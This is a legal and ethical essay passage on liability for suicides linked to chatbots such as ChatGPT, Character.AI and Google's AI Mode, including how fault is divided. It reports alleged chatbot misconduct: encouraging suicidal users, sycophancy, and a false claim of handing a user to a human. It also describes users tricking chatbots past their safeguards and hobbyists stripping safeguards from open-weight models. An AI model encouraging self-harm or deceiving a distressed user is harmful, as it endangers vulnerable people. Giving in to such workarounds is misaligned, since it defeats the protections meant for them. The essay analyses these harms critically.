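OpenAI has changed ChatGPT repeatedly since these deaths, sometimes substantially. In September 2025 it announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and introduce parental controls within a month (OpenAI, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the model of August 15 with that of October 3. The score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on a test of conversations showing emotional reliance on the chatbot, and from 0.273 to 0.926 on a mental health test.

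These are OpenAI's own tests, built from deliberately difficult conversations, and they don't measure deaths. But they are quite strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI made these gains in about seven weeks, and its October report describes no scientific breakthrough. Staff defined the harmful behaviour, measured it, asked clinicians to check the definitions, and trained the model to do better. OpenAI can reply that it needed a newer model to get these results, but it would then have to explain why it couldn't have done something similar with the older one.

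The problem also seems to have been harder to fix than the first results implied. OpenAI had claimed more than 95% reliability in long conversations. About seven months later, it reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by a further 50% in scenarios where the danger emerged gradually, and by 39% where the signs were spread over several chats. OpenAI didn't publish the scores behind these percentages, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

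Whether jurors hear about OpenAI's later repairs to ChatGPT may depend on whether it counts as a product or a service. California judges exclude evidence of later repairs when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. The state's Supreme Court has allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases. If ChatGPT is a service, the families could lose their strict liability claim and some of their most useful evidence. A judge might still admit OpenAI's written explanations of what went wrong, because they are not repairs.

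### The cost of too much caution

Under the risk-benefit test, jurors have to consider what an alternative design would have made worse. The alternative that sounds safest, a chatbot that ends the conversation when someone mentions suicide, would stop the chatbot from encouraging that person. But it would also cut off people who have nobody else to talk to at that moment, and teach others not to mention the subject.

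A hypothetical example shows how much depends on which alternative a family proposes. Suppose 100,000 people discuss suicide with a chatbot and 50 of them die by suicide within a year.

| Design | Deaths it prevents | Deaths it adds | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | n/a | n/a | 50 |
| Ends every conversation about suicide | 10 | 15 | 55 |
| Keeps talking, but withholds dangerous details and doesn't endorse hopelessness | 8 | 1 | 43 |

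A mother whose son was one of the 10 could prove that he would have lived if the chatbot had ended the conversation. She should still lose on that theory under the risk-benefit test, because the design she proposes would cause more deaths than it prevents. If her son was also one of the 8, she could win by proposing the other design. Nobody has the real numbers, but the example shows why arguing that the chatbot should have refused to talk to him is riskier than it sounds.

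OpenAI's recent changes are closer to the last row. Its models now try to answer the safe part of a request and withhold the rest. The company also checked whether the safety summaries made ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This is good evidence that the change has little downside for most people, but weaker evidence about the downside for a suicidal user who finds the chatbot more guarded and stops confiding in it.

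Calling for outside help has drawbacks too. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, and that it was considering letting users choose a trusted contact for the chatbot to alert. A contact the user has chosen seems much less likely to frighten him than a police officer at the door, but someone who doesn't want to be stopped may not choose one.

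### Failure to warn

Garcia also claimed that Character Technologies should have warned people about the app. Much of the argument about design doesn't apply to this claim, because a company can give a warning without changing its model. Causation then depends on what someone would have done after reading the warning.

The defendants argued that Garcia hadn't alleged that she monitored Sewell's use of technology or routinely read software warnings. Under Florida law, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the plaintiff didn't read the warning provided or already knew about the danger. Conway found no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings, and accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. At trial, the defence could have questioned her about other warnings she had received.

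A warning to a parent may be more effective than a warning to a user. Sewell's parents sent him to a therapist and took away his phone, so they would probably have acted on a clear warning about the chatbot. They might have acted months earlier, and his therapist would have known what to ask about. Shamblin was an adult, and his parents claim that a warning about psychological dependency would have made him more sceptical and led him to seek help. A warning seems less likely to have that effect on someone who is already dependent, though one on his first day might have worked better than one in his sixth month.

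Shamblin's parents also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message saying it was handing him over to a human when no human was there. If so, the company gave him false reassurance when he most needed accurate information. To win on this point, they would still need some evidence that he believed the message, or that he would have contacted someone else without it.

Failure-to-warn claims should become harder to win as chatbots' dangers become better known. A parent in 2023 could plausibly have known nothing about companion apps, but a parent who has spent 2026 reading about lawsuits against OpenAI may have to explain what a warning would have added to what they already knew.

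### Misuse

OpenAI argues that Adam misused ChatGPT by breaking its rules. In California, though, misuse defeats a product liability claim entirely only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise a jury can treat the user's conduct as shared fault and reduce the damages.

The families reply that a company has to design for the misuse it can foresee. Carmakers have to consider what happens to passengers in a crash, even though nobody buys a car to crash it. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who say they want to hurt themselves, so it plainly expected such users. A rule against discussing self-harm would also put every suicidal person who asks ChatGPT for help in breach of the terms, including those it refers to a hotline, which can't be what the company wants.

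The defence is stronger when the user got around a safeguard. A user who invents a story to obtain an answer after several refusals has acted deliberately, and the company has at least tried to stop him. How much this helps the company depends on how hard the safeguard was to get around. If a teenager only had to claim that he was writing a novel, his success is evidence of a weak safeguard as much as of misuse. The company's position is much stronger if he had to spend hours on an elaborate deception.

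Terms of use are also a poor basis for holding children responsible. Minors can generally disaffirm contracts, and Garcia disaffirmed any that Sewell had made with Character Technologies. Few jurors will blame a child for breaking an age rule if the company knew or suspected his age and let him continue for months.

### What jurors decided about social media

No jury has yet decided a chatbot case of this kind. The closest case was tried in Los Angeles in 2026. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., claimed that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

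Because Kuhl had ruled that the platforms were not products, the jurors did not apply either test for a defective product. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) asked them whether Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram" and, if so, whether its negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. It then asked whether Meta should have known that Instagram was dangerous when a minor used it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", whether users would fail to realise this, whether Meta failed to warn adequately when a reasonable company would have done so, and whether that failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The jurors answered yes to every question and reached the same conclusions about YouTube.

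Jurors didn't have to say on the form which feature had harmed her. This helped the plaintiff a great deal, because they could blame the design as a whole without deciding how much autoplay had contributed. If Schulman uses similar questions, the families in San Francisco may not need to prove causation separately for sycophancy, memory and each of the other features.

Jurors sided with K.G.M. 10–2 on negligence and harm and split 9–3 on damages, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design*. California requires only nine of the 12 jurors to agree in a civil case. The damages came to $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google (Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026)).

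Because of Section 230, jurors were told throughout the trial not to consider the content K.G.M. saw. Meta argued afterwards that other people's messages, likes and photos had caused her addiction, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. Kuhl refused a new trial in June. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Both companies have appealed.

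That instruction would make little sense in a chatbot trial. An endless feed might keep a girl awake whatever it contains, but sycophancy affects a user only through what the chatbot writes. American University's *What Does the Meta and YouTube Ruling Mean* (2026) predicts that the design theory could hurt chatbot companies more, because they can't argue that third parties wrote the content. This is right about Section 230, but the families would also lose a convenient way of keeping free speech out of the trial. A judge might tell jurors to treat the replies as evidence of how the model worked, and not to punish the company for any opinion in them. Jurors who have just read what a boy's chatbot wrote to him on the night he died may find that hard to do, and an appeals court may doubt that they followed the instruction.

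K.G.M. is also alive, so her jury didn't have to decide whether a suicide broke the chain of causation, or whether someone who died would otherwise have lived.

Later trials could have answered some of these questions, but the social media companies have mostly settled. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $17.1 billion to state attorneys general and others. In the weeks before a November trial over two teenagers' claims, TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap settled. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, because it is hard to show that a specific feature caused a plaintiff's harm. He thinks they are settling cases they might win because their argument is subtle and jurors don't like the companies. If chatbot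 companies do the same, families may receive a great deal of money without any appeals court deciding whether design can cause a suicide.

After a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found thousands of violations by the company, a judge ordered it in August to restrict its AI chatbots, display warnings, and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta disagrees with the verdict.

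### New duties in California and Europe

Some legislatures now specify precautions that companies must take, so plaintiffs don't have to persuade a jury that those precautions were reasonable. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also regularly remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. New York requires a similar protocol.

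Anyone injured as a result of a violation of SB 243 can sue, but they must still prove that the violation caused the injury. A family could prove that a company lacked the required protocol and still fail to prove that having one would have saved their son. Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer died before the law took effect.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 goes further on the points that have caused American families the most trouble. It treats software as a product, so a company can't avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service, and it covers medically recognised psychological injury as well as death. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, so it is debatable whether it covers a chatbot that was already on sale and receives a new model every few months.

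The directive also makes causation easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and where technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules should help most in proving that the training caused the replies, since the company has nearly all the records and even its engineers can't fully explain the model. They may help much less in proving that the replies caused the death, because no one knows what the person would have done without them.

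## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer, user and others

Punishing a model for encouraging someone to die would be pointless, even though it produced the words, and it has no money to pay the family. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, argues that blame makes sense only if its target can feel the effect, and that machines currently can't. That leaves people and organisations to hold responsible, and most of these cases involve several of them.

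### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody is responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. This principle fits ordinary machines well because their manuals describe what they will do. The operator is responsible for accidents when the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.

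Matthias argues that engineers who train machines instead of writing explicit rules gradually lose control over them, and that nobody else gains enough control to be responsible. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. Nobody programmed it to do that. Its makers might be able to prove that it will work well on average, but they couldn't have predicted what it would do that day, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame them.

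Applied to a chatbot, Matthias's argument is that the model isn't the kind of thing we can blame for its reply, and the engineers, whom we could blame, didn't write it. This is partly right, since nobody at OpenAI chose the sentences that Adam Raine read. But a company also makes general decisions, such as whether to release the model, just as a tiger's owner decides to keep it without being able to predict whom it will bite. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts he discusses without properly advertising their dangers. That concession covers much of what the families allege, which is that companies released chatbots they knew to be risky without warning anyone.

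*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes the ethicist Deborah Johnson's argument that responsibility gaps come from people's decisions, not from the technology. In her view, a gap appears only if developers choose to build and release something they can't control. The paper also warns that holding algorithms responsible may turn them into "liability shields".

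Matthias assumed that society can't do without learning machines, and gave the examples of planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. Society could much more easily do without an app on which teenagers flirt with characters from a fantasy series, or at least wait longer for it. A company that can delay such a product has a reason to do so if it doesn't know what the product will do.

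Compensation doesn't depend on finding someone to blame. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) calls responsibility for intelligent machines a "nonproblem", because what we need in practice is to give people incentives to behave well. It suggests that making designers pay may sometimes help even when they took every available precaution, and strict product liability can already require this.

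Bereaved parents often want an explanation as well as money, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), gives a reason to think they are owed one. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to act as if the death had nothing to do with him, and the child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened. Kiener holds that people must answer for a harm in this way if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if not at fault. Many people have such obligations when a company builds an AI system, so he thinks AI leads to an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

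Kiener's condition still requires causation, so it can't help a family that can't prove it. But it explains why a confidential settlement might leave parents dissatisfied even if the payment is generous.

### California's AB 316

California bars one use of the gap argument in court. AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone. They may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

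The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences and evidence (California Legislature, 2025). OpenAI can still make its main arguments in *Raine*, because it blames Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and his alleged misuse of ChatGPT rather than claiming that ChatGPT acted on its own.

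A company can also use part of Matthias's argument to dispute foreseeability. It can't argue that its model acted autonomously, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the model to behave as it did. This is still better for families, because the autonomy defense would excuse every developer equally, while the foreseeability defense depends on what the particular company's tests and incident reports showed. A family's lawyers can ask to see those records.

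### Google's role in Character.AI

The order in *Garcia* is the most useful ruling so far on companies further up the supply chain. Google didn't run Character.AI, so Megan Garcia argued that Google had either supplied a component of the app or aided the company that made it.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that, under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Judge Conway distinguished supplying a component from publishing an idea. Google would not have supplied a component if the founders of Character Technologies had merely used published technology like that behind LaMDA, their earlier chatbot at Google. Conway compared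 this to a case in which a maker of generic drugs had copied another company's label.

Garcia alleged that Google had built the first version of the model, contributed intellectual property, and provided specialised chips and cloud services without which the app would not have been a product. Conway held that this was enough for the claim to proceed. She contrasted it with a case in which a car seat maker had worked with Saturn on the seats' design but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the cars.

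To claim that Google aided Character Technologies, Garcia had to allege that Google gave substantial assistance and actually knew about the wrongdoing, not just that it recklessly failed to notice. Conway thought a jury could infer knowledge from allegations that Google's own researchers had reported dangers in LaMDA. She also distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim that Twitter had aided the terrorist group ISIS, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs, while anyone could use Twitter.

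The inference about knowledge is the weakest part of this ruling. Google's researchers may have known that LaMDA could mislead people without knowing that a different company was later offering a defective app to children. Conway had to read the allegations generously, but at trial Garcia would have needed evidence of what Google knew about Character.AI itself. Google's licensing deal may show that it benefited from the technology, but the deal can't have contributed to Sewell's death, because Character Technologies announced it five months afterward, in August 2024.

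BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in January to settle several families' suits. As a result, no jury will decide whether Garcia was right about Google.

### Building on someone else's model

Suppose a small firm offers a companion app for widowed people, using a model rented from a large developer. The firm instructs the model to play a devoted partner and never leave that role. One user describes a plan to kill himself. The chatbot stays in role and encourages him, and he dies by suicide.

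The developer could have tested how its model responds to suicidal users, but it may never learn who uses the app. The firm that runs the app knows that its customers are bereaved and often isolated, and it chose the instruction that kept the chatbot in role. But it can't retrain the model, and it may know little about how the model behaves after 500 messages unless the developer tells it. If the death required both the model's tendency to follow such instructions and the firm's instruction, both companies' decisions are factual causes.

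If a court followed *Garcia*, a developer that only sold access on standard terms could argue fairly convincingly that it did not participate in designing the app. It could still be liable if the model itself was defective, for example because it followed such an instruction even in an emergency. A developer that knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations should also have told the firm, since a companion app depends on them.

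On Character.AI, another user may have written the character's description. A teenager who creates a gloomy prince character for her friends controls only that short description. She can't check the ages of strangers who chat with the character, interrupt their conversations, or know that one of them is suicidal, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for much. Someone who writes a character to push people towards suicide is more like Melchert-Dinkel, because he has the intent that companies lack. Even then, the company could have screened the description before offering the character to others.

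Sewell also wrote personas for himself, which affected how the characters replied to him, though how much is unclear from the complaint. A company that described these personas as the user's own contribution would be blaming him for using a feature as intended.

### A chatbot on a school laptop

In early November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google in a California court. The girl, whom they call Emma in the complaint, survived. Her school had blocked Google's Gemini app and ChatGPT, but she could still use AI Mode, a chatbot-like feature of Google's search engine.

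In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for Emma's parents allege that the AI first appeared in response to an ordinary search, and that within months she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. They also allege that she became convinced she had several serious mental disorders, and that the chatbot helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress from her family. According to BNN Bloomberg, Google said it was reviewing the claims and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has moved to federal court, and there is no sign of a ruling yet.

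Reports conflict on whether schools could turn AI Mode off. Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that administrators had complained they could not. But according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), Los Angeles schools disabled it on students' devices at the start of this school year. That doesn't prove Emma's school could have done so by March, because Google may have changed the settings since then. If the school couldn't turn AI Mode off, it had taken reasonable care by blocking the chatbots it could, and Google defeated those precautions by putting another chatbot inside the search engine.

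On March 17 the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral". News reports say the school then warned Emma's parents. Her lawyers say the warning came instead from a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier but was still receiving alerts because the software was misconfigured. Emma's mother logged in to her daughter's account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and Emma's father intervened in time.

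If the former counsellor had ignored the alert and Emma had died, Google would probably have blamed the school, and the school's mistake and the chatbot might both have been causes of her death. In the other lawsuits, companies can question whether a warning to parents would have made any difference. A warning apparently did in Emma's case, though one rescue can't show how often it would. Emma's lawyers allege that Google withholds records of students' chats from schools and parents, while ordinary account holders can see their own. If so, Google had the best information about the danger, but the school and her parents were in the best position to act on it.

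The table shows how safeguards and information are usually divided. OpenAI belongs in both of the first two rows.

| Party | Safeguards it controls | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and the model's default replies | How the model treats suicidal users in tests, but often not who is using it |
| Deployer | Instructions to the model, age checks, alerts and time limits | Who its customers are and, if it keeps logs, what they write |
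| Writer of a custom character | The character's description | Almost nothing about strangers who use it |
| School | Which sites and apps its devices can open, and monitoring | Warning signs in a student's work or behaviour |
| Parents | Access to devices at home, and medical care | Changes in their child, but rarely the chats |
| Therapist | Questions, treatment and emergency steps | What the patient and family disclose |

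### Parents and clinicians

When a company blames someone else for a teenager's death, it will often be the parents.

A parent who ignored repeated requests for help may deserve some of the blame, but Sewell's parents did more than many would have. Confiscating his phone may have been a factual cause of his death, but it was a sensible response to what they knew, so it shouldn't make them partly at fault. Even where one parent was careless, there seems to be little reason to reduce the other parent's compensation.

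In early 2024 it would have been harsh to fault Sewell's therapist for not asking about chatbots. After two years of publicity about these lawsuits, a therapist who sees a withdrawn teenager probably should ask. But patients like Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT what she hid from her therapist, may still deny that anything is wrong.

### Dividing an award

When several parties are at fault, American juries usually assign each of them a percentage of the fault, and the person who was harmed can be assigned a share too. This is called comparative fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the state's basic rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they carelessly cause to others, except to the extent that the injured person "willfully or by want of ordinary care" brought the injury on themselves.

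Suppose a jury values a family's losses from a man's death at $10 million. It finds the developer 50% at fault, the deployer 20%, his doctor 10% and the man himself 20%. The court subtracts his share, which leaves $8 million, but the deployer is bankrupt.

Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $8 million from any defendant, who can then seek reimbursement from the others. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its share. The table's figures for the joint rule are based on the developer paying the family in full and then recovering the doctor's share.

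| Party | Share of fault | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | 50% | $7 million | $5 million |
| Deployer pays | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| Doctor pays | 10% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Man who died | 20% | n/a | n/a |
| **Family receives** | | **$8 million** | **$6 million** |

Under joint liability, the developer must pay the bankrupt deployer's $2 million, which the family would otherwise lose. This gives a rich developer a reason to care about who builds on its model. Joint liability can also be harsh, because the doctor would owe the entire $8 million if both companies were bankrupt.

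California combines the two rules in negligence cases. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as lost earnings, but only severally liable for non-economic losses such as companionship. Loss of companionship usually makes up most of the award when a teenager dies, so the result would be close to that in the last column. But California courts generally hold companies that supplied the same defective product jointly liable for all the losses, which gives families another reason to want chatbots classed as products.

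The man's own share of the fault can matter even more. In Florida, since 2023, a plaintiff who was more than half at fault has generally recovered nothing for negligence. If the jury put the man's share at 51%, his family could still be awarded $4.9 million in California but would get nothing in Florida. A jury could therefore defeat the whole claim by assigning him most of the fault, even if the judge had refused to treat his suicide as a superseding cause.

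According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American law apportions liability partly by fault and partly by the strength of each party's causal connection to the harm. Causal strength matters especially in strict liability, where there may be no fault to compare. But nobody can measure whether a doctor's missed appointment contributed more to a suicide than a chatbot's memory feature did, so the percentages of liability will be rough.

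### Whether to count the share of the person who died

The Washington appeals court in *Hunt* held that a hospital could not escape liability by blaming the act it was supposed to prevent. The same reasoning counts against reducing the damages such a hospital owes.

If a chatbot's design was careless because it endangered suicidal people, the company can't reasonably blame a user for his suicide, just as the maker of a child-resistant bottle can't reasonably blame a child for opening it. But the company can reply that it never took charge of the user as a hospital does of a patient, and that an adult who uses its product keeps some responsibility for his own safety.

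This reply is more convincing about conduct other than the suicide itself. If an adult was thinking clearly when he spent hours deceiving a chatbot to get around its safeguards, a jury might reasonably count that against him. But someone who does this to harm himself is often in the state of mind the safeguards are meant for.

Reducing the award is also unlikely to make anyone safer. A driver who might lose part of his compensation has one more reason to wear a seat belt, but a person in a suicidal crisis is very unlikely to be influenced by what a court might later award his parents. The reduction mainly takes money from relatives, who may have done nothing wrong.

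The best argument for counting the man's share of responsibility is that the company should pay only for the harm it caused. However, the causation requirement already protects the company if he would have died anyway. The word "willfully" in California's statute is a bigger problem for families, because most suicides are deliberate. If a court read it as assigning the whole loss to the person who died, it would in effect restore the suicide rule.

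### Whether responsibility adds up to one

Percentages work for dividing damages because the payments have to add up to the award. Moral responsibility doesn't seem to work this way. If two managers know that a model encourages suicidal users to end their lives and both approve its release, neither becomes half as responsible because the other also approved it. If responsibility were divided like damages, a company could make each manager nearly blameless by having more managers approve the release.

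Gardner's example of the hired killer supports the same conclusion. So does the ordinary legal rule, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that wrongdoers who jointly cause a harm are each liable for all of it. Courts divide the damages among them, but that doesn't mean each did only a fraction of a wrong.

Philosophers speak of a "problem of many hands" when so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to know who is responsible for what. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted lights in the captain's cabin. The chapter concludes that several people were morally responsible but that it was hard to work out how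 much each was to blame. In Matthias's gap, by contrast, even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible.

Most chatbot cases look more like the ferry case. If the allegations are true, investigators with access to a company's records could identify who chose a training reward, who shortened the safety tests and who approved the release. But the people on the ferry had failed at recognised tasks, whereas an engineer who made a chatbot a little warmer may have done what any competent colleague would have. Several reasonable changes can together make a product dangerous, and then perhaps no individual deserves much blame, although the company still had a duty to test the result.

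Kadish uses "complicity" to mean taking part in another person's wrong. This fits Google's alleged role better than it fits a chatbot company's relationship with a user who died, because Garcia accused Character Technologies of a wrong that Google could have assisted. A company that rents computers to thousands of customers isn't complicit in everything they do, but it would be much closer to complicity if it tailored its services to a product it knew was unsafe. Proving that Google was complicit would not have made Character Technologies any less responsible.

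It is better to judge each person's responsibility by what they did, what they knew and what they could have done instead than to divide a fixed total among them. This doesn't make everyone involved fully responsible. A teenager who wrote a chatbot's gloomy prince character and an executive who ignored a failed safety test may have contributed to the same death, but they deserve very different reactions.

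### Control, knowledge, profit and prevention

One could assign responsibility to whoever controlled the danger, knew about it, profited from it or could most easily have prevented the harm. For ChatGPT, these descriptions mostly fit OpenAI, because it trained the model, ran the service, stored the chats and earned the revenue.

In *Garcia*, control, knowledge and benefit were less concentrated in one company. Character Technologies controlled the app, Google may have known about the dangers earlier than anyone, and much of the benefit went to Google after Sewell had died. In Emma's case, Google controlled the chatbot, but her parents stopped her.

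Control seems the best starting point for dividing responsibility, provided it includes control over the decision to release a product and not just over each reply. Profit is a better reason to make a company pay than to blame it, since an investor can profit from a product without influencing it. Knowledge of the risk is a good reason for blame, but a company could escape blame by deliberately not investigating. The ability to prevent harm is too broad by itself, because it would also include a friend who might have prevented the death by happening to phone.

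The principles conflict most over open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own computer. Suppose a company releases one with reasonable safeguards. A hobbyist retrains it as a companion that never refuses anything and posts it online for free. A lonely man downloads this version, talks to it for six months, and dies by suicide after it encourages him. No company has seen the chats, and nobody could have received an alert.

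The hobbyist had the most control over how the chatbot behaved, and he knew he had removed the safeguards. The developer had no control after publication, because it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The developer could have expected somebody to remove the safeguards, but neither it nor the hobbyist knew this man existed. Perhaps nobody made a profit, unless the free model attracted customers to the developer's paid products. The developer could have prevented the death by not publishing the weights, and the website that hosted the altered version could have made it harder to find.

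AB 316 would stop both the developer and the hobbyist from blaming the model, but not from blaming each other. The weights would probably count as a component under Conway's reasoning in *Garcia*, since the hobbyist used the actual model and not just a published idea. But the developer took no part in his project, so the family would probably have to show that the original model was defective.

If a model counts as defective whenever someone can remove its safeguards, developers may stop publishing weights. That would be a loss, including for people who want to talk about suicidal thoughts without a company storing what they write. But if the developer is never liable for altered versions, the family can sue only a hobbyist who probably can't pay.

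It would be unreasonable to blame the developer for not monitoring conversations it couldn't see, but it chose a kind of release that made monitoring impossible. It therefore had more reason to test the model first, including after the kind of retraining hobbyists commonly do. If those tests showed that a slight change produced a chatbot that encouraged suicide, the developer should share responsibility with the hobbyist. If the hobbyist had to work hard to defeat careful safeguards, he bears most of the responsibility. If the original model would have encouraged the man without any retraining, the developer is in much the same position as OpenAI, except that the only record of the chats may be on the dead man's computer.
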